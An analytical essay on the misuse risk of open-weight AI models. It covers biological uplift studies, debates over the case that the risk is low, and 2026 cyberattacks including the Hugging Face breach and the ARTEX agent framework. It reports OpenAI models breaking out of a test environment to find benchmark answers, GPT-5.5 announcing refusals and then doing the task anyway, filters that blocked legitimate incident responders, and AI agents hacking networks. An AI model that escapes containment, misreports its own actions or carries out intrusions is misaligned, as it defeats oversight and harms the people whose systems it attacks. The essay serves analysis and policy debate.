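In 2024, RAND and OpenAI both tested whether a language model helps people more than the internet alone. RAND had a dozen small teams plan fictional biological attacks over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Expert judges saw no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Biologists with access scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher,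 but neither difference was statistically significant.

Both studies were too small to detect modest effects, used models from 2023, and tested what people could write down. They are now mainly of historical interest, although people still cite them as evidence that language models offer nothing beyond what is already on the internet.

### Large gains on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, who mostly worked at Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices newer models and much more time. Over two months, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from six tests, including the VCT. They alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did long computer-based tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could consult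 several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Opus 4.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that the experts had taken with only the internet. This comparison favors the novices, because the experts had at most half an hour per question. Some participants also had experience in testing language models, which a typical amateur would lack.

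The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices ignored good answers or asked questions in ways that didn't produce them. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a model helps its user, even when the whole task takes place on a screen.

### Small gains in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a much harder test, a randomised trial in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. They worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them what equipment to use.

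The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap in that task was wider and statistically significant.

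The AI users also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks after the first into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. From all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

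| Study | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | 17 people | Finding information | Retrained Llama 2 gave some nearly all of it, but there was no internet-only group |
| RAND, 2024 | A dozen small teams | Planning a fictional attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | Up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, neither significant |
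| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Tests and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

Although the trial was large for its kind, so few participants completed the central tasks that it was too small to answer its question. Before it began, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete those tasks. Outside experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead of the internet group.

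The study was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. It was harder in that they could work only during sessions over eight weeks. With a year, the AI group might have turned its early progress into more completed tasks, although the extra time would also have helped the internet group.

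### How high scores and weak results can both be true

Laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply, and this may partly explain the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing it.

But clumsy hands can't be the whole explanation. Suppose success requires both the right knowledge, which a person acquires with probability k, and the manual skill to use it, with probability h. The chance of success is then

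success = k × h

If AI raises k from 20% to 80%, success becomes four times as likely, however small h is. The advantage in the laboratory can be much less than fourfold only if the knowledge gap itself has shrunk.

That could easily happen over eight weeks, because people with only the internet had time to search, watch videos, fail and try again. As an invented example, suppose this raised their k to 60%, compared with 80% for people with AI, and h was 8% for everyone. Then 4.8% of the internet group and 6.4% of the AI group would finish, or about four people compared with five. The advantage would be 1.33, close to the effect that Hong and colleagues estimated, and a trial of this size would almost never detect it. A large advantage on a test can therefore be consistent with a small one in the laboratory.

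The participants' conversations with the models suggest other reasons. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. But for a task that required exact DNA sequences, they often gave wrong ones, and participants couldn't tell that they were wrong. AI users ordered their materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

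Better models may correct some of this, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They mention that newer systems specialised in biology make significantly fewer errors when analysing sequences. Other problems may last longer. A model with more knowledge won't necessarily help a beginner who doesn't know what to ask, although one that monitors the work and prompts the beginner with questions might.

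### Whether the lower line has been crossed

Participants in the laboratory trial could use Opus 4, the model Anthropic had been unsure about, and many had roughly the basic technical background that Anthropic's threshold describes. The trial is therefore the closest thing to a direct test of the argument's first premise. Its results make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 give beginners a very large benefit, but they don't rule out a benefit that could matter, and those models are now old. Repeating the trial with a 2026 open model, retrained to be as helpful as possible, would be far more informative than another round of multiple-choice questions.

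If developers should withhold any model they can't show to be below the threshold, open models have already crossed the line. Anthropic couldn't show this for Opus 4, and open models lag only a short time behind closed ones, so the conclusion requires no new evidence of harm. But nobody has shown that any open model significantly helps beginners, so the case fails if that proof is required.

I find neither rule obviously right, and the choice between them depends on the stakes.

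Greenblatt estimates that open models past this threshold would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, and waiting for proof of danger would be a poor way to handle a risk of that size. But it is very hard to prove that a model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon, so a strict rule might block every strong open model with any knowledge of biology.

### Help for experts

The doubt about closed models now concerns the higher threshold. Anthropic no longer gives the same assurance about its current models as it does about its 2025 models, because the evidence is uncertain on whether the current ones could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It therefore restricts many biological questions on Fable 5.

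SecureBio's work with GPT-5.5 suggests what such help might look like. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of the model. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in a study that was still unpublished. It also misread a paper and repeated the mistake until an expert pointed it out. The model tended to offer general direction without practical detail, so the scientists thought it would probably be of limited value to novices but might still help experienced people.

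Experts can also use specialised AI models, many of them open-weight, that design proteins or predict their shapes. On their own, these models are of little use to a beginner, but the risk may increase if a general model can choose and operate them for the user. SecureBio tests this with nine tasks. GPT-5.5 showed a strong understanding of the tools but refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. In some runs it announced a refusal and then did part or all of the task anyway. A user could remove the refusals from an open-weight model of similar ability.

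Anthropic's five published cases of possible biological misuse all involve working scientists, several of them in state-supported research. In one case, the company's filters limited a researcher to its weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged mostly clerical. In another, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic doesn't take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most in ordinary civilian science.

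Anthropic worries that the same research can lead to a medicine or a weapon, and that a filter can't distinguish users who want one from users who want the other. It concludes that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. This conclusion suits Anthropic's business, and a well-staffed state laboratory may gain little from a model beyond saved time. But if Anthropic is right, no safeguard built into an open model would be enough, because nobody can check who downloads it. If open models continue to trail by four to eight months, their developers will face the same uncertainty about help for experts by the middle of 2027.

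## The case that open models are far from catastrophic misuse

Plenty of people know these test results and still think open models are a long way from enabling a catastrophe. They give four reasons, often all at once:

1. Attackers don't mainly lack knowledge. They lack materials, practical skill or the wish to attack.
2. An open model adds little to what existing tools and information already allow.
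3. Wide access to strong models helps defenders more than attackers.
4. Earlier alarms of the same kind proved wrong.

Each of these four arguments could be true even if the others are false, and each fits some dangers better than others. The first fits biology much better than hacking, because a hacker needs little more than a computer and the model can do much of the skilled work. The third fits hacking better than biology. Few people rely on all four. Saxe, for instance, makes the third argument but also calls GLM-5.2 an emergency.

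### Materials, skill and intent

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, makes the first argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon designed at a Russian institute. The institute sent samples and detailed protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there couldn't make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three more years. The whole effort took five years, and the resulting weapon still differed from the original.

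Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a protocol contains only what its author can put into words. The rest is tacit knowledge, some of it held by one person and some spread across a team. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by working with someone experienced. Even if a model's instructions contained no errors, they wouldn't give a beginner these skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that making a dangerous agent is only the first stage of making a weapon, and that people in secret programmes learn slowly because they have to hide their work.

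Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity practitioners for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, and they also stressed attackers' intent. Germs are bad weapons for most purposes, because nobody can aim or time an epidemic, and vaccinating one's own side first would give the plan away. AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier to plan, so it hasn't yet changed which weapon a calculating attacker would choose. This argument is less reassuring about the rare person who wants to kill as many people as possible, no matter who they are.

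Two of Olvera's experts estimated how many Americans already have the skill and access to misuse a viral genome. One said 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone, and the other said 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone using the equipment at night.

The gap matters because the argument is stronger if the higher estimate is right. If thousands of people could carry out an attack and none has, almost nobody with the ability wants to, and a model that gives a few thousand more people the ability adds little risk. If only 50 people could, their restraint is weak evidence about everyone else. Lack of skill would then be the main barrier, and anything that lowered it would be more worrying.

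Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined attacker can acquire practical skill alone, although chemicals are more forgiving than living cells, which die if mishandled. The Soviet case may overstate the difficulty, because it concerned factory production of a germ that hardly ever spreads between people, and some of the later stages may matter less for a contagious one. Of the uplift studies, the large laboratory trial supports the first argument best, but it was too small to rule out a real benefit from AI.

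### The record of bioterrorism

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed nobody. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* similarly cites a review that found 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters caused deaths. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019. The totals differ partly because some lists include hoaxes and threats.

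Some groups have carried out biological attacks and killed no one. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo but infected nobody, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and US officials blamed a government scientist who worked on biodefence. The only fatal attack of the three thus apparently came from an expert, which fits the view that few people have the necessary skill.

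A median doesn't capture rare extreme events. The median number of deaths in the 42 incidents is zero, and the average is about 0.1. If one of them had killed a million people, the median would still be zero, but the average would be about 24,000. People who worry about engineered pandemics are worried about an incident of that kind.

Alexander's case rests on the danger growing gradually, not on the median. He thinks AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. He expects that someone will then kill two people where they would have killed one, and that governments will panic and ban open models. He grants that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody attempts one between those two points.

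The historical figures can be used to estimate roughly how likely that is. Suppose AI takes two years to go from doubling the danger to multiplying it a thousandfold, and that the doubling raises the share of fatal attempts from 1 in 42 to 2 in 42. With one attempt a year, the chance of at least one fatal attack in those two years is about 9%. With ten attempts a year, it is about 62%. Alexander expects AI to increase the number of attempts, and he thinks damage from hacking will alarm governments anyway.

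Even a clear warning might not help much, because investigators would have to discover that the attacker had used an AI model, and a ban wouldn't recall the models already public. Alexander isn't really a sceptic about the danger, since he doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run. But he thinks that fighting them now would fail and use up political goodwill.

### What existing tools already allow

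The second argument is about marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 paper on that subject, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan make it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Kapoor is also a fellow at Mozilla, which supports open models. They point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download fuzzers, which for years have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted them and could often use them better than attackers, because defenders had fuller access to the systems under test. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models are a real improvement, but think fuzzers were a bigger one, which society has already absorbed.

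Security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security) that a model's performance depends heavily on its harness, the software that gives it tools and decides what it does next. He reports that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's results at finding vulnerabilities with a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness. If that holds generally, withholding a new model's weights achieves little, because people can get similar results by improving the software around an older model.

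The comparison with fuzzers covers only part of an attack. A fuzzer finds an input that crashes a program, but it doesn't write the exploit, steal passwords, or work its way through a company's network. AI agents did all of that at Hugging Face in July. Aisle's result was also about finding flaws, not using them.

The second argument also doesn't show that open models are far from dangerous. If older models in good harnesses can already do serious damage, the next release may well add little risk, but then models crossed an absolute threshold some time ago. Schneier is closer to this position. He thinks control is futile and that defenders need the best models because capable attackers will have them regardless.

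### The letter of July 2026

Companies have put the most effort into the third argument. On 24 July 2026, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter it had organised. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to prevent American limits on open models. Fortune (2026) counted 25 initial signatories, including Nvidia and Palantir. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, but Anthropic had not.

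The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, rehearse and respond to attacks. They add that closed models aren't inherently safe, because thieves could steal them, customers could misuse them, and they could fail in ways that outsiders can't see. If everyone depends on a few providers, each provider is a single point of failure. With open models, many more people can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories therefore want protections tied to demonstrated harms and oppose premature restrictions.

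The need for comparable models is a good reason to give them to defenders but a weaker reason to give them to everyone, because a closed service for vetted defenders could meet the same need if it were broad and quick enough. The comparison with open-source software is also loose, since nobody can read weights the way programmers read code. The letter doesn't mention biological weapons.

A company's business model can help predict its position on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Nvidia benefits from every model that needs its chips, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it can run. OpenAI and Google don't fit this pattern neatly, but signing the letter committed them to little, since it names no level of ability at which they would have to publish or withhold anything. Three days after the letter appeared, Nvidia launched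 an alliance of more than 25 companies. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

Dario Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published the same day, accepts much of the letter. He agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He also rejects a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the criminals who would misuse them. But he doesn't accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, with biology as his main example, and he wants models rigorously tested before release to find out.

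Amodei is right that the signatories assume that defenders have the advantage. They give reasons why it might exist, but no measurements. The tests he proposes would provide only some of the missing evidence. Evaluators can measure whether a model writes exploits or answers virology questions, but the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how quickly hospitals install updates and how many criminals change their methods. A trial in which one team attacks a network and another defends it, both with the same model, would measure that balance more directly, but it wouldn't show how long a real organisation takes to act on what it learns.

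### The breach at Hugging Face

Supporters of the letter had a recent example from Hugging Face. In mid-July, the company detected an intruder that had uploaded a rigged dataset, used it to run commands on a server, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to assess the damage from a log of more than 17,000 events, far too many to read quickly by hand. They sent parts of the log to leading closed models, identified in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

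The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running it locally also meant they didn't have to send the stolen credentials recorded in the log outside the company.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng calls this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, similarly said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

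This single case shows that filters can lock out a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that a downloadable model can do the work instead. It also gives some support to the letter's warning about closed models, because the intrusion came from closed models. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had broken out of a test environment while looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test.

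One case is not enough to show how often this happens, or whether it outweighs the help attackers get from the same models. Hugging Face published its success, but a criminal who used GLM-5.2 to plan a break-in would not disclose it. The company is also an unusual victim because it has AI specialists and powerful hardware. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a small firm could do the same with a much smaller model, which is the more important question for most defenders.

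A faster approval process might also have solved the problem. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security teams, which gives them stronger abilities with fewer refusals. But such a programme helps only the companies already in it. Schneier points out that some American companies had special access at the time and thinks Hugging Face was probably excluded. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready on one's own machines before an incident, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

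The Hugging Face case is even less help in deciding where to draw a line. GLM-5.2 had to read and explain attack commands, and in testing it was only moderately good at building exploits. Its usefulness to Hugging Face is a reason to want open models of about that strength, but it doesn't show whether defenders also need one that can build complete browser exploits.

### Whether defenders have gained more so far

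Saxe gives broader evidence in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, an interview from after GLM-5.3's release. He thinks AI has so far been more useful to defenders than to attackers. Defenders have used it to repair tens of thousands of flaws, and Google found and fixed thousands in what he believes was its Chrome browser. Attackers were mostly still tricking people into giving them access or using flaws that were already known. Saxe also calls AI monitoring of networks a game changer. Even the largest companies have only dozens of people following up suspicious activity, but they could have thousands of AI agents doing it.

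Much of this is an argument for AI in general more than for open weights. Google has its own closed models, and the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview were also using a closed model. The argument relies heavily on the Hugging Face case because it is one of the few in which the model's openness clearly made the difference.

Saxe thinks it reasonable to assume that cybercrime will get a lot worse over the next few years, and he doesn't predict that defenders will stay ahead. Banks and technology companies have hundreds of security staff, while a regional group of hospitals may have an IT person and a colleague who has picked up some security. He says AI has made software engineers perhaps three times as productive and may do the same for criminals. He suggests that policymakers plan as if three outcomes were equally likely: nothing changes, things get somewhat worse, or attackers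 acquire armies of AI agents.

### Putting the defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan give a more general reason to worry less about open weights. They argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can manage its risks with mostly familiar tools. They also say a model can't be the main barrier to misuse, because whether a task is harmful depends on context the model lacks. A persuasive email, for example, could be for a sales campaign or a fraud, and the model writing it has no way to distinguish the two.

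Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore put the main defences where the harm would occur. For fraudulent email, these are spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, they are checks on dangerous materials and on orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work whether or not the attacker's model refuses harmful requests. If they are right, publishing a model's weights removes less protection than it seems to, because the safeguards lost were not the important ones.

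They contrast this approach, which they call resilience, with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear controls were enormously expensive but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. In their 2026 essay they estimate that restrictions delay the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most, and they worry about what governments would have to do to delay it longer. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of those restrictions, and the same technology now protects online banking.

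This argument is persuasive about where defences should be, but the danger of a release depends on which defences exist at the time. Suppose an open model makes ten times as many people able to attempt some attack. A check that stops nine out of ten attempts would cancel the increase, but not while legislators are still debating it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested far too little, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. Their view therefore implies a threshold, at which a model's abilities exceed what society's defences can handle, although they don't say how to measure it.

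Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved closer to that threshold. In 2025 they wrote that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting them would be counterproductive unless this changed. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they now think it plausible that AI agents will upset this balance, and they consider the evidence strong enough to justify urgent action. They admit they underestimated how quickly models could improve at hacking. But they still think dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is far from causing serious harm, and they see the Hugging Face incident as support for this.

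### Old alarms and old reassurances

The fourth argument has many examples. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, warnings that new technology would let amateurs make biological weapons date back to the 1980s. Synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR each prompted such warnings before AI did. In computer security, people have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s. Saxe recalls that when Russian hackers cut off electricity to a couple of hundred thousand Ukrainians, the operators switched to manual control and restored power within hours. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 are another example.

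Five false alarms are only limited evidence that the next alarm will be false too. Even if each were an independent and equally good test, five in a row would be statistically compatible with a chance as high as 45% that the next alarm is right. Some of the alarms were also partly correct. Kapoor and Narayanan note that when malicious software first spread across the internet by itself, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. And some threats may have done little harm because the warnings led people to prepare.

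The reassurances have aged badly too. In 2023 a common reason for calm was that language models were too limited to be dangerous. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent defender of open models, argued that they couldn't really plan and that their errors would accumulate. If each token has a probability e of sending an answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

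(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. On this account, models could not do long tasks, however they were trained.

The weak point of this argument was its assumption that a model can't recover from mistakes. A model that can run commands can detect when one has failed and try another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took many thousands of actions and still reached the database they were seeking. Saxe, who ran such tests at Meta, recalls that two years earlier models could complete perhaps half of the first step of an attack, whereas now they can complete every step, though not stealthily. LeCun may still be right that language models won't reach human intelligence, but an attacker doesn't need them to. The limits of 2023 models are therefore no longer a good reason to publish weights. The first three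 arguments are better reasons because they don't depend on the models being weak.

### What would prove each argument wrong

The first argument would fail if beginners with an open model did much better at real laboratory work than beginners without one. A larger and longer version of the 2025 trial, with a current model, could show this. Cheap automated laboratories would also undermine the argument, because beginners would no longer need the manual skill themselves. Olvera lists such automation among the developments that could change the practitioners' minds.

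For the second, the telling result would be that moderately skilled people in an uplift study hacked far better with an open model than with free security tools and a closed model. Investigators could also show that attackers in real cases completed steps they had repeatedly failed at before. The baseline has to stay fixed, because otherwise almost no evidence could refute the argument.

The third predicts trends, and would be in doubt if attackers began to rely more on newly discovered flaws than on deception, if they exploited flaws faster than organisations could repair them, or if losses at hospitals, schools and small firms rose steeply while they were using AI for defence. Saxe says that no part of the US government tracks all these signals together, and he is recruiting someone to run an organisation that would.

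One serious attack that depended on an open model would end the run of false alarms cited in the fourth argument. But a developer can't observe such an attack before deciding whether to publish, and a quiet year looks much the same whether the danger is absent or rare. The developer can learn more from the evidence on the other three arguments.

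## What happened after capable weights were published

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. If models this good at hacking make damaging attacks much easier, some of the damage should have appeared by December. These few months barely test the claims about biology, because there has been only about one recorded bioterrorism attempt a year.

### What each side predicted

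The most alarming predictions date from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects three of them. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that if abilities like the model's spread, the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", with attackers able to pick from unknown flaws in almost all software.

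Sceptics expected more hacking too. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that criminals with open models would do "some number of billions of dollars in damage". He didn't think this justified acting in advance, because society can see that kind of harm and respond to it, whereas a hostile superintelligence would hide until it was ready to win. In April, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the worry about hacking was "more nuanced" than earlier alarms about open models, because the weakness of the world's computer systems was much more tangible than a hypothetical bioweapon.

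The two sides disagreed mainly about scale, and hardly anyone gave a number. "Severe" could mean anything from a bad year for insurers to a failed power grid. Wiblin's prediction also assumed that criminals would get Mythos in April, when defenders had barely begun repairing the flaws it could find. That never happened, and GLM-5.3's weights came out more than four months later. An autumn with little damage wouldn't refute him, though it would count against anyone who expected GLM-5.3 to cause a disaster.

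### The attacks on record

Most of the named attacks involve ARTEX, a free program that turns a language model into a hacking agent. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and agents then look for weak points, try to break in and try to copy out data, with little further direction. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects an open or closed one. Its developer released it in July or August and said it was for authorised security testing.

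The FBI reported in an alert of 13 November, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against financial firms, governments, health care and energy companies, among others. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea they took the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Attackers also compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026). Amazon found groups that stole login keys for AI models and used those models to search for more keys.

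The developer took the code down on 8 October, but by then others had copied it. For *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still distributing it. In early November, *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reported that the security firm Censys had found 1,465 machines with ARTEX control pages publicly visible on the internet. The FBI puts the figure at over 1,600 and thinks the full number of installations is probably much higher.

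On 3 November, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency also expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to its announcement *Cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September. It explained that attackers were combining hacking frameworks such as ARTEX with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to AI companies' services (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network (Faisal,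 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). ARTEX was also reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission.

The largest reported increase comes from Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is a rise from fewer than seven a day to about 52. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches. But a break-in at one supplier can produce reports from dozens of its customers, so the number of separate attacks may have grown by less.

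The attack on Taiwan's government came before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. In August, Axios reported that the security firm Dream had found that attackers used open-source AI agents to automate the attack. "Open-source agents" also describes the software that directs a model, and such software, like ARTEX, can run on a closed model.

On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It reported automated campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. A presidential order requires the agency to write "super intelligence" for AI, so the title doesn't indicate how capable the attackers' models were. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or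 culprits. Another agency, CISA, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

Some alarming events of the autumn don't belong on this list. In mid-November, Microsoft 365 failed, a fault grounded flights across the United States for hours, and several large banks had problems. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the outages to ARTEX, and officials attributed most of them to technical faults. Hackers did use a flaw in the web service Optimizely that week to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations, but hackers were carrying out such attacks long before they had AI agents.

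### Twice as many known flaws

People began calling October "Black October" after a run of disclosures of critical software flaws, including one known as PHP2Shell and another involving GitLab, a service where companies store code. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

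If the share of known flaws that attackers exploit has held at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with the number of known ones. At that rate, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers have used, compared with at most 700 for the 2025 total. The actual increase may be smaller, since British officials said at the start of November that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation rise in step with discovery. It may also turn out to be larger, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws disclosed in October.

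A long list of known flaws is also partly good news, because somebody reported each one, usually so that it could be repaired. Horne said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month.

A bigger drawback of using the exploited share to judge the autumn's attacks is that much of what the attackers did wouldn't affect it. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new. The FBI describes attackers who link several small configuration mistakes until they control a system, and who run scripts that try passwords on many accounts. Public lists of software flaws don't include badly configured servers or guessed passwords, so break-ins of this kind could increase tenfold while the exploited share stayed at 1.4%.

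### Which attacks involved open models

| Attacks | Evidence about the model | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage and data theft, December 2025 to August 2026 | Anthropic saw attackers using Claude | Closed |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's models broke out of a test | Closed |
| Taiwan's government, reported in August | Dream found open-source agents, but the report names no model | Unknown |
| ARTEX campaigns as a whole, since August | The FBI found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek Flash | Mostly open |
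| South Korean financial firms, ConnectWise, European Commission | ARTEX, which works with either kind | Unknown |
| British incidents since September | The NCSC mentions open models and resold access | Both |
| Japanese breach reports, October | Suspicion of AI in many cases | Unknown |
| Campaigns in the FBI's December warning | ARTEX and other frameworks | Unknown |

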